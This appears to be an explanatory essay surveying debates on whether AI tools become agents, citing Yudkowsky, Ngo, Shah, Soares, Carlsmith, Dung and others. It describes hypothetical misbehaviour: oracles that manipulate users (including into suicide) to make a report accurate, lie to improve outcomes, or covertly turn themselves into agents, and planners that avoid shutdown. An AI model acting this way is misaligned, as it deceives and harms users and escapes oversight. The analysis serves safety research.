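Yudkowsky adapted an example from a reader's comment. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will inevitably die soon and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. It predicts that the patient will respond by committing suicide. That would eliminate the disease at no cost and make the report accurate, so the answer scores very well.

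Other ways of scoring lead to other failures. If the system scores how good the outcome is, it may tell the user something false because the outcome would be better if the user believed it. If it scores how happy the user is, persuading the user to take drugs could raise the score. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists further worries about oracles, including that they might manipulate users into asking easy questions or change the world to make it easier to predict.

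None of this can happen when A* searches a road map, because the map doesn't include the driver's beliefs or reactions. A system that scores explanations by their effect on the reader has to include the reader in its world model. The reader's reactions then become part of what the search selects, as roads do in A*.

Drexler's proposal to score each plan by its results if followed is a partial answer. A separate program could then describe the winning plan and be scored on how faithfully its description matches the calculation. But a perfectly faithful description of Deep Blue's calculation would be the whole tree of billions of continuations. Someone has to decide what to leave out, and doing that well requires some model of what a reader will understand. Developers could probably keep that model simple for a driving route, but it is harder to see how they could for a new drug or an economic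 policy.

Yudkowsky thought "show the user a plan" was an English phrase that did not yet describe a program. The actual program would take input from a webcam, send output to a monitor, and optimise some function of the monitor, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he admitted that he had made little progress on stating precisely what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion.

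### The debate over intelligence and agency

In September 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky took up the question again in an online debate moderated by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Ngo thought people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. By agency he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods.

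Ngo starts with how humans came to have both reasoning ability and agency. Our ancestors had to survive in harsh environments and compete with one another, and genes pass on so little knowledge that each generation had to learn about the world afresh. Training a network on mathematics or science applies far less pressure of this kind. He cited GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

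Yudkowsky answered with an analogy about cars. Training that makes a system very good at driving red cars will also make it able to drive blue cars, even if it was never trained on one, because the two skills are nearly the same. He thought solving hard problems and gaining power over the world overlap in the same way, since both involve searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. He said that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they still design cars. He thought GPT-3 lacked agency because it had memorised many shallow patterns, which he did not expect to add up to general intelligence.

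Ngo replied that people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this can happen, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much more inclined to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

They came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted that developers could plausibly build a superhuman theorem prover that was not agentic, perhaps by combining memorised patterns with a separate search procedure like AlphaZero's. A computer can check a formal proof, so the system would not have to explain itself to anyone. He thought science was riskier because people have to judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is itself planning. A system that only analysed data from experiments it had no part in would fall between mathematics and active science.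 He also said he knew of no way to save the world with a theorem prover. This mattered to him because he expected that someone would have to use an early AGI to stop others from building dangerous ones.

Ngo then suggested a limit on how long a system could keep track of a task. A system trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. As he recalled, developers had trained the language model Transformer-XL on passages of about 380 tokens and found that it could use about 4,000.

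When Ngo proposed a system that only writes plans down for people to look at, Yudkowsky asked, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" He gave the example of an extremely intelligent system that designs tiny machines and outputs the DNA sequences needed to build them. He saw no obvious difference in safety between sending the sequences straight to a laboratory and having a person retype them into an email. In his view, a strong enough search is dangerous whatever the details of the planning process.

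Ngo tried to separate making a plan from pursuing a goal. A planner could take a description of an imaginary situation and return a plan that would work there. It would have to reason about consequences, but it would not choose its output to achieve anything. Yudkowsky granted that this design was coherent and might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that ordinary training would produce it, and said that if someone entered the real situation instead of an imaginary one, the planner would become the dangerous kind with no change to its internals. Soares noted that some people would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a single line of code could remove the difference.

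Tallinn had made much the same point with his master program, and in both cases the shortness of the extra code proves little. Yudkowsky adds that the planner is dangerous even before anyone writes that code, because a person who follows its plans does what the code would do. To support this, he has to show that the plans themselves are likely to be harmful and that people will fail to notice.

In November 2021, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed his summary of the earlier debate with Yudkowsky. Shah agreed that reasoning about consequences was a major source of danger and that powerful plans require it. But he argued that if a system only states its plans, they have to be complicated enough to fool the people who carry them out before they can cause a catastrophe. He thought such a system might therefore need to be more intelligent to be dangerous, perhaps enough that people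 could get the help they need from it first. Yudkowsky did not think that limiting the system to stating plans helped much if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. If they were too weak to have large effects, he said, the system would be as safe and as useless as a rock. When people got stuck on whether such a system was an "agent", he preferred to continue the discussion without the word.

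Shah's point holds for plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky's example of a plan they cannot understand is megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which nobody could check line by line. The two still disagree about how much people could achieve with less extreme plans. Shah expected AI systems to improve gradually as their rules of thumb became less shallow, while he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change.

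Ngo's more basic complaint was that he could not tell whether Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism (choosing actions for their results) was precise enough to base predictions on. He asked for an impressive prediction made in advance, so that he could distinguish a clear concept from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard. He compared the idea to probability theory, which people trust without requiring that it lead to the discovery of a planet. He did predict that enlarging models like GPT-3 would probably not be enough to produce AGI. Language models have since become far more capable, but this does not settle whether he was right, because developers also added reinforcement learning.

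### What successful plans have in common

Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tried to explain Yudkowsky's idea through a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. The conversation considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth claims that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources as an instrumental goal, and that most also involve someone or something that chooses actions for their results. He also claims that most ways of acquiring resources conflict with what people value, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them all. These claims are about the plans on the list, before any agent has chosen or executed one.

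Asking an oracle for 100 plans and throwing out the bad ones is unlikely to work if acceptable plans are very rare. Suppose that picking out the acceptable plans from among those that work takes 30 bits of information, as much as specifying the results of 30 coin tosses. Then only about one working plan in a billion is acceptable, and a batch of 100 will almost certainly contain none. The researcher may also fail to recognise a bad plan. Raemon adds that training an oracle to give plans that seem reasonable might produce plans that only seem so.

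The essay *Tools want to become agents* gives a specific case of this argument. The person in charge of a very capable tool has money, energy and influence, but the tool itself may be their most useful resource. For almost any goal, then, the best plan the tool could propose is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could also be a complicated scheme that does this as a side effect, without saying so openly.

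The argument depends on what kinds of plan are on the list. The four-place map allows only two plans, and neither involves acquiring anything. The argument also depends on how a system chooses from the list. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to plans chosen at random, but a language model trained on human writing tends to produce plans like those people have written, most of which are tolerable. The worry is more serious if developers then train the model to produce whatever works best, because this rewards it for departing from the human examples. We cannot tell how far it would depart by counting plans.

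Soares added in the comments that many plans are too long to write down. A biologist decides on each experiment after seeing the results of the last. Twenty experiments with three possible outcomes each can turn out in about 3.5 billion ways, and a complete plan would need instructions for all of them. It would also have to work out in advance how to rethink the biology after each surprise. People avoid this by leaving a reasoner in the plan, with an instruction such as "do the experiment and think about what you find". According to Soares, an oracle asked for such a plan can return one of four things:

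1. a report that it found no plan
2. a report that it ran out of memory or time
3. a plan that includes running some reasoner as events unfold
4. a request to keep sending it observations, in exchange for one action at a time, which people will not understand by default

The first two are useless. The third moves the safety problem to the reasoner in the plan. With the fourth, the oracle itself directs events, and calling it an oracle doesn't make it safe. A grandmaster who asks an engine for every move uses it this way, which is harmless in chess because the engine can only suggest moves.

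Soares allowed that a cure for cancer might not need any of this, since a huge amount of fast trial and error could be enough. Other readers questioned his claim even for chess. An oracle could not list every move in advance, but it might write a book that taught a beginner to play far better. One reader doubted that a book could help so much, because a beginner would still calculate slowly and blunder. He dropped this objection after learning of research on "machine teaching", in which carefully chosen examples greatly speed up learning.

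The book matters because it puts a person in the place of the reasoner in Soares's third option. If an oracle teaches biologists, they can respond to surprises themselves, and nobody has to trust a new artificial reasoner to do it. The book could still mislead them, and the approach works only for problems that well-taught people can solve. Soares would probably say that nobody needs a superhuman oracle for those problems.

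### From chess to taking over the galaxy

Ngo replied to Raemon's dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The form of the argument stays the same for each one.

| Version | Task | Does the argument hold, in Ngo's view? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beat a grandmaster at chess | Clearly not |
| B | Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely not |
| C | Solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers | Probably not |
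| D | Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| E | Cure cancer | Open |
| F | Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| G | Take over the USA | Open |
| H | Solve the alignment problem, making AI reliably do what people want | Open |
| I | Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument |

Chess engines beat grandmasters by search, without acquiring resources. If the argument fails for chess, anyone who applies it to cancer has to explain how curing cancer differs from playing chess. People need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but Ngo pointed out that machines beat humans at chess so easily because humans are badly suited to abstract thinking. Less agentic machines might also beat humans at medical research.

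One reader suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a large company are both hard, but the company involves far more contact with the world. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty instead of at half or ten times it. Another reader admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but thought some tasks were clearly above it. This reader argued that a company with a real product in a competitive industry has to outwit its rivals, and that a system able to do this is not far from realising it could outwit people in general.

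Others thought the difference lay in what the system can consider. A chess engine can consider only legal moves, because programmers can describe them all. A person told to beat AlphaZero might look for money and computers to build a better program rather than start by studying chess, and a general system that knew about the outside world could do the same. Some readers imagined a sufficiently powerful optimiser drugging its grandmaster opponent. Ngo replied that an extremely capable and agentic system would misbehave on almost any task, so such examples reveal little about the task itself. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* system able to do each task would have to be.

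People who agree about what chess engines do still disagree about whether they have goals. In *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares claimed that being able to carry out long tasks is more or less the same thing as behaving in a way that looks like wanting. A chess engine steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent plays, as if checkmate were its goal. *Chess bots do not have goals* objects that an engine does not react to illegal moves, lure weaker opponents into mistakes or seek out more games to win. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, raises the same issue for advanced AI. It grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

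Both descriptions of the engine are accurate. It adapts to anything that happens on the board, but its world model contains only the board, so it can't respond to anything else. This favours the answer based on what a system can consider over the one based on difficulty. Chess is already very hard for people, and making it harder would not enable an engine to consider its opponent's life outside the game. Difficulty matters indirectly, because many hard tasks require knowledge of people, money and computers. One reader noticed that writing a poem is an intermediate case, because people judge the result and manipulating them might be easier for a system than writing well.

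The case of a cure for cancer is less clear. A search through molecules can be nearly as confined as a search through chess moves, and a clinical trial can test the result even if nobody understands why the drug works, though only for the effects its designers thought to measure. A plan for a whole research programme, however, would involve hiring, funding and persuasion. Whether the argument applies to version E therefore depends on how much of the work people give to the system.

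Ngo's own hope was that AI would become very good at science while still comparatively bad at gaining power. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. By 2026 AI systems were producing original mathematics, so researchers can begin to test Ngo's hope against real systems. He accepted that comparing abilities would eventually stop helping, because a sufficiently capable system could take over the world even if that was the thing it did worst.

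## The view that agency comes in degrees along several dimensions

Many researchers treat agency as something a system can have more or less of, as Ngo did when he asked how agentic the first system able to cure cancer would have to be. They usually add that agency has several components, so one system can be more agentic than another in some respects and less in others.

The case for degrees is easiest to see if we imagine developers turning A* into an autonomous AI one step at a time. They first give the program live traffic reports, then have it recalculate when the driver misses a turn. Next they let the driver ask for "somewhere good for lunch" instead of typing an address. They connect the route to the steering, at first only on motorways and with the driver's hands on the wheel. Then they let the car choose when to recharge, and finally they let it carry paying passengers while its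 owner sleeps. Almost everyone would call the last system an agent, and outside AI textbooks few people would call A* one. But it is very hard to identify the step that produced the first agent.

The reasoning resembles an old puzzle about baldness, in which losing one hair never makes a man bald but losing all his hair does. Most people conclude that baldness comes in degrees. Karnofsky could reply that connecting the route to the steering is a much bigger step than losing a hair. A defender of the degrees view would answer that this step also divides into smaller ones. The car might at first wait for the driver to confirm every turn, later only changes of route, and later still only unusual changes. Karnofsky himself suggested something similar when he wrote that people could stop reviewing certain kinds of request once these had proved reliable.

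### Four characteristics and six systems

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to sort systems into agents and non-agents. They listed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal that people give it without their spelling out how.
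- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its developers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its developers built it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, reads papers, follows up bibliographies and writes the text. WebGPT, a language model that could search the web, needed only the topic and did some of this work itself. The user no longer had to specify which papers were relevant, but also lost the ability to do so. Chan and colleagues wanted to counter the idea that developers fully control their systems, though they insist that people remain responsible for the harm.

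Chan and colleagues' remarks on factory robots fit less well with a graded view. Many such robots run for long periods without an operator, but the paper says they "are autonomous but do not have agency", because they affect only the product they are making. On a graded account, the robots should have at least a little agency. Perhaps a high rating on one characteristic adds very little agency when the others are low.

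The definitions from Chan and colleagues suggest the ratings below for the six systems described at the start, from A* to a language model in a loop. Chan and colleagues did not rate these systems themselves. The chess engine here is one that plays online.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* on a map | Low: people supply the map, the costs and the search method | Low: a person drives | High: it minimises miles exactly | Medium: each road depends on the last, but only for one trip |
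| Navigation app | Low: only the route and the travel times are left to it | Low: the driver steers | High: it minimises predicted travel time | Medium: it predicts traffic for one trip |
| Chess engine | Medium: it finds its own moves, within fixed rules | High: software plays the move without approval | High: it plays to win | High: it picks moves for positions many moves later |
| Watson on *Jeopardy!* | Medium: clues can be about anything, but engineers designed the analyses | High: it buzzes and bets by itself | High: it maximises its chance of winning | Medium: bets take the rest of the game into account, answers do not |
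| Language model answering questions | High: a request in plain words says little about method | Low: a person decides what to do with the answer | Medium: training rewarded good answers, but no single quantity explains them | Low: the task usually ends with the answer |
| Language model in a loop | High: it picks its own subgoals | High: scaffolding runs its calls, within its permissions | Medium: it keeps working at the task, but has no explicit objective | High: each call depends on earlier results |

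Someone else might change a few of these ratings by a step, but probably not in a way that puts all six systems in a single order. The chess engine rates higher than the question-answering model on three characteristics and lower on underspecification. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, holds that one system literally has more agency than another if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, the language model in a loop has more agency than the same model answering questions.

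But it does not have more agency than A*, because A* rates higher on goal-directedness. This odd result seems to come from the definition, which gives a system a high rating for having a precise objective even if it does nothing to pursue that objective when something goes wrong. None of the four characteristics covers feedback, so A* and the navigation app also get identical ratings, although only the app detects when the car leaves the route. Breadth does not count either, so the chess engine ranks above Watson, which could handle questions on almost any subject.

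### Where the lists disagree

Other lists fill some of these gaps. Ngo proposed six traits in 2020, and Dung uses five dimensions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four dimensions, each with numbered levels. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes an agent as a point in a seven-dimensional space, where clusters of points might correspond to types of agent.

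| What counts towards agency | Chan and colleagues | Ngo | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chai and Railton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal | Goal-directedness | Consequentialism | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness; expectation; decision-making |
| Planning | Long-term planning | Planning; scale; coherence | Planning | Goal complexity | Planning and self-monitoring |
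| Needing little instruction or supervision | Underspecification | – | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Affecting the world | Directness of impact | – | Efficacy | Efficacy | – |
| Adjusting to what happens | – | Flexibility | Autonomy, in part | Goal complexity, in part | Learning |
| Representing itself or its reasons | – | Self-awareness | Intentionality | – | Representation, in part |
| Breadth | – | – | – | Generality | – |

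All five lists include goals and planning, but "goal" does not mean the same thing in all of them. Ngo distinguishes the objective that designers select a system to do well at from any goal of the system's own. Insects, for example, can build complex societies by instinct without understanding what their behaviour achieves. On this view, the objective of minimising miles belongs to the designers of A*. In Ngo's sense, a system's own goals show up in how it thinks. A system with such goals would consider many possible plans, choose among them by their outcomes, and know that it is part of the world it affects. He thinks a calculator probably has none of his six traits, while a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes people around congestion.

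Dung sets a lower minimum standard. He counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and holds to them when disturbed, and if attributing that goal to it helps people predict or understand its behaviour. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because saying that it "wants" correct sums doesn't help predict what it will display. Supposing that a chess engine is trying to capture the queen can sometimes help us understand its moves, so the engine does qualify. Dung also describes a higher level, at which a system represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, instead of merely having learned that certain actions tend to work. Neither he nor Ngo offers a formula, though other researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness.

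The sharpest disagreement is over systems that affect the world only through people. Dung holds that a language model that outputs only text lacks even minimal efficacy. He accepts that by the same standard people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency, although they rate highly on everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do count influence through people. They combine the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it acts in, which may be simulated, mediated by humans, or physical. A system with constrained impact gets level 1 in a simulation, 2 through people and 3 in the physical world, and each step up in impact adds another level. The top level is 5. They rate four systems, with every scale running from 0 to 5:

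| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, with software tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 therefore has more efficacy than AlphaGo on this account and none on Dung's. The two accounts differ over whether a human intermediary takes agency away from the system, so more careful measurement would not settle the disagreement. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about much the same question.

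Generality is the most doubtful of the dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that not every definition they survey explicitly includes it. A system that could answer any question and did nothing else might reach the top level of generality, so breadth seems to measure ability more than agency. They have a practical reason for including it, since a general system can spread problems from one sector to another, but that makes generality useful for regulators to know about rather than part of agency.

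Chai and Railton give feedback more importance than Chan's list does. On their list, learning means noticing when an outcome differs from what the system expected and revising the expectation. They would call a robot vacuum cleaner a low-level agent if it maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. They say the same of a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to anchor. A grain of sand in a current may follow a similar path, but it does not move by using information or internal resources to reach a goal. The navigation app rightly has more agency than A* on this list.

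Intentionality, as Dung defines it, is the most demanding dimension on any of the lists. It means acting for reasons. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. His examples are humans and perhaps some intelligent animals.

The lists have not converged since. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compiled the attributes that 21 works ascribe to agentic AI and found that "temporal coherence" came from a single recent paper, although other works discussed memory under different names. Some of the differences are only in vocabulary. But there is real disagreement about whether a system's influence through people counts toward its agency, and without settling that, nobody can say even roughly how much agency a chatbot has.

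### Planning an answer

Dung's assessment of language models depends on what happens to the text after the model outputs it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses more on how a system arrives at its output. One property he used to identify systems that might seek power over humans was *agentic planning*. A system has this property if it uses a world model to form plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Such a planner uses a model of what its actions would cause and selects the ones whose outcomes rate highly. A machine does not have to follow this procedure literally, as long as what it does is close enough that the description predicts its behaviour.

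Carlsmith does not require any particular opportunities for action, and he states that systems that can only answer questions can qualify as agentic planners. For these systems, giving an answer is the action. Suppose two oracles are asked how a company should enter a new market. One writes the kind of business plan that usually follows such a question in its training text. The other predicts how the directors will react to each possible answer and gives the one most likely to bring about an outcome it favours. Both present a plan and leave people to carry it out, but only the second is an agentic planner, because Carlsmith excludes systems that merely generate plans, unless they do so to select outputs that promote their objectives. Drexler's adviser that recommends the worse plan because the client is more likely to accept it would also count.

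So a system that only answers questions can still be an agent, and the two oracles could be hard to tell apart. Carlsmith notes that a model like GPT-3 might do something like agentic planning when it produces text, and that it may not be possible to tell from the text whether it does. He is also unsure about AlphaStar, a program that carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, because it may not represent the long-term consequences of its moves. He counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner and says that thermostats and balls rolling downhill clearly are not.

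Game programs complicate the distinction between agentic planning and merely generating a plan, though. A chess engine that plays online seems to plan agentically for the same reasons as AlphaGo. When a grandmaster uses the same engine to study a position, it seems merely to generate a plan, yet the calculation is identical. Either agentic planning depends partly on what people do with the output, or the engine plans agentically in both cases and merely generating a plan is rarer than it seems.

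### Measuring the machine's share in bits

In simple cases we can put a number on how much of the choosing has moved from the user to the machine. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes Yudkowsky's method. It ranks all possible outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the one achieved, and compares that count with the total. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives a result in bits, where each bit stands for halving the possibilities. If an app narrows *N* equally likely routes to the best *k*, it has done

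log<sub>2</sub>(*N* / *k*) bits of selection

and the driver, who picks one of the *k*, does the remaining log<sub>2</sub>(*k*). With 1,024 routes there are 10 bits to share out, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

| What the app does | Selection by the app | Selection by the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a plain map with all 1,024 routes | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Shows the best 32 routes | 5 bits | 5 bits |
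| Shows the best three | 8.4 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Shows the best two | 9 bits | 1 bit |
| Shows only the best | 10 bits | None, but the driver has a veto |
| Drives the best route itself | 10 bits | None |

On this measure, the shift is smooth. Narrowing 1,024 routes to 512 adds one bit of selection, and so does narrowing two routes to one, although only the second change leaves the driver with no choice of route. Going from showing the best route to driving it adds no bits. Anyone who thinks, like Karnofsky, that this step is the important one has to explain its importance by something other than the amount of selection.

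One possible dimension of agency is the power to veto. In information theory, a driver who rejects one suggested route in a hundred contributes only about 0.08 bits per trip on average. This measure ignores the stakes of each choice, so a veto counts the same even if the rejected route crosses a flooded bridge.

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution, such as what would happen if nobody acted. If the driver would otherwise have picked at random from four familiar routes, one of them the best, the app does only 2 bits of selection. If we add absurd detours until there are 1,048,576 possible routes, the app does 20 bits by showing the same route. And if we count the choice of destination, a driver who picked it from 1,048,576 addresses has already done 20 bits, twice as much as the app does in the table. The method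 needs a preference ordering too, and a driver who cares about scenery would rank the routes differently.

Even with an agreed baseline, a large amount of selection does not amount to agency. A pocket calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers picks one answer from the 10<sup>20</sup> possible strings of twenty digits, which is about 66 bits, but nobody would conclude that it is more of an agent than the navigation app. In the discussion of *measuring optimization power*, one reader gave the example of a program that plays provably correct checkers. The reader argued that if the program solves the game as deterministically as water runs downhill, then playing checkers seems to need no optimisation power. The formula avoids this conclusion because it depends only on the result, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that looks up the answer.

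### Agents whose parts are in different places

So far each rating has applied to a single program. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this may be the wrong unit. They divide agency into four features:

- *goals*, the things an agent is trying to achieve
- *implementation capacity*, the ability to act
- *situational awareness*, an understanding of the relevant facts
- *planning capacity*, the ability to choose actions that further the goals

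A system needs all four to be an effective agent, but they need not be in one place. When someone drives with a navigation app, the driver supplies the goal and the steering, and the app does most of the planning. Awareness is divided between them, because the app has traffic data and the driver can see pedestrians.

People often divide these features among themselves. A coach helps a client plan but relies on the client's description of the situation. A management consultant also investigates the situation. An employee who builds a website to a brief plans and acts, but toward someone else's goal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect AI to allow a much fuller separation of these features. They already see this in software that calls a language model with a goal written as text.

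This gives Karnofsky some support, because it describes a planner that works towards a user's goals without having any of its own. People can do something similar, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues caution that in practice it might be hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it a goal. The separation also means that a safety rule that inspects one component at a time could miss an agent. A planner that cannot act, a sensor network with no goals and a robot that follows instructions might each get a low rating, but a short program connecting them could produce an agent. Tallinn's master program was an early example of such a program. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly point out that the same language model can have very different profiles depending on the software around it, so they recommend reassessing a system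 for each deployment.

One reader of the proposal doubted that the components could be separated so neatly, because capable agents make plans to find out more, which ties their awareness closely to their goals and their ability to act. The reader therefore expected components developed together to work better than components from different sources, but did not claim to know by how much.

### Thresholds on a smooth scale

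Water warms by degrees and still boils at a definite temperature. Similarly, even if there is no first agent, a gradual increase in some ability could bring about an abrupt change in what a system does. Correcting mistakes is a good example. Suppose that a plan is slightly off course, that each step multiplies the remaining error by 1.2, and that the system then removes a fraction *c* of it. After each step the error has changed by a factor of

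1.2 × (1 − *c*)

If the system removes 15 percent of the error, the factor is 1.02, and an error of one mile grows to about 7 miles over 100 steps. If it removes 20 percent, the factor is 0.96, and the same error shrinks to about 90 feet. The second system corrects only slightly more of the error, but it can keep going indefinitely, while the first gets lost on any long task. The threshold is at one sixth, where the factor is 1.

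The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a ladder of methods for deciding what to do, which suggests where other thresholds might be:

1. Do what worked for your ancestors.
2. Do what has worked for you.
3. Do what has worked for others like you in similar situations.
4. Imagine various plans and do what worked best in your imagination.
5. Learn from experience how to think, including how many plans to consider and when planning is worth the effort.
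6. Learn how to think by imitating others and by imagining how a new way of thinking would turn out.

Each rung is more general and takes more computation than the one before. A system on the fourth rung can correct its plans, while one on the fifth can correct how it makes them. Kokotajlo's example of the fifth is a person who brushes their teeth automatically after working out how to do it the first few times. This difference matters because a better method carries over to every later plan, whereas a corrected route helps with only one trip.

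A* compares imagined routes, so it is on the fourth rung for its one narrow problem, but it skips the second and third because it neither learns nor imitates. A reader of Kokotajlo's proposal put AlphaZero on the fifth rung and a suitably prompted GPT-3 on the fourth. The ladder makes most sense for animals, whose abilities may well build on one another in roughly this order. Machines can have a higher ability without the lower ones, which is a reason to prefer several dimensions to a single ladder.

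Kokotajlo has also compared agents to fire, which takes in heat and fuel and produces more heat. A planner can likewise use data, money or influence to get more of them, and then make better plans. The process grows if each round yields more than it uses up, and dies out if it yields less. The yield can rise smoothly past the break-even point. Kokotajlo concedes that this is not quite what people ordinarily mean by agency, but the shift from dying out to growing would matter a great deal to anyone competing with such a system.

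Some accounts on which agency comes in degrees also set a minimum. Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the same of a system that pursues no goal. A robot that moves entirely at random might affect the world without help and still not meet this minimum. Carlsmith is concerned with a much higher threshold, *strategic awareness*, which a planner has if its world model can predict, for example, what would happen if the planner had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. He says that strategic awareness also comes in degrees, but a planner with none of it cannot plan to avoid shutdown.

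Systems can pass these thresholds in different orders. The navigation app corrects its plans without executing them. AlphaGo improved by learning from its own games, but its world model covers only the Go board. A language model in a loop may accurately describe what more computing power would allow and still lose track of a long task. Those who think agency comes in degrees can therefore accept that particular thresholds are real and important, but deny that any one of them marks where a program becomes an agent.

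## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

On another view, a system is an agent if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. He was writing about belief, but others have since applied the idea to agency.

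### Predicting a thermostat, a chess engine and a navigation app

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it would do if filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

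All three stances work on a thermostat. The intentional stance describes it as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees and turning off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. But that description adds very little, because "turns off the boiler at 20 degrees" is just as short and predicts the same thing.

The intentional stance is much more useful for a chess engine. Hardly anyone could predict the engine's next move by working through its code, but a player who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will not take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett points out that a typical position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones. The stance therefore rules out most moves even when it cannot identify the exact move.

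What we predict the navigation app will do depends on which goal we attribute to it. If we suppose that it wants to save time and believes the traffic reports, we can predict that it will route the driver around a jam. But if it wanted the driver to *arrive* early, we might also expect it to exaggerate the jam when the driver ignores its advice, which it doesn't do. "Wants to display the route with the lowest predicted time" fits better, but it almost just describes the program. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a tool wants anything. On Dennett's view, saying so isn't an error, but it tells us little that we didn't already know from the app's design.

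### Why some goal always fits

It is not enough to find a goal that fits what a system has done, because there always is one. In the critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky granted this for Google Maps. It is true even of a program that doesn't work. Suppose a faulty route-finder always returns the 9-mile route through A on the four-place map, although the route through B is only 7 miles. Let its utility function be

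*U* = 1 if the program returns the route through A, and 0 otherwise

The faulty program maximises *U* perfectly. We can construct such a function for any system by assigning 1 to whatever it did at each step and 0 to everything else.

Rohin Shah used this point in 2018 against a common argument about advanced AI. Someone might pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the apple. They would then have the same apple and three fewer pennies. Proponents of *coherence arguments* infer from such cases that a very capable system would avoid circular preferences and so act as though it were maximising a utility function. Some people concluded that it would therefore pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows Shah in rejecting this last step. Any history of behaviour,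 even the circular fruit trades, is consistent with coherence, because the system could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

This reply fails if we allow only utility functions that rate final outcomes, such as how much fruit and money a person ends up with. Going round in circles then counts as a mistake. But this conclusion assumes that the system's utility function rates only outcomes, which needs separate support, for instance from how developers train the system.

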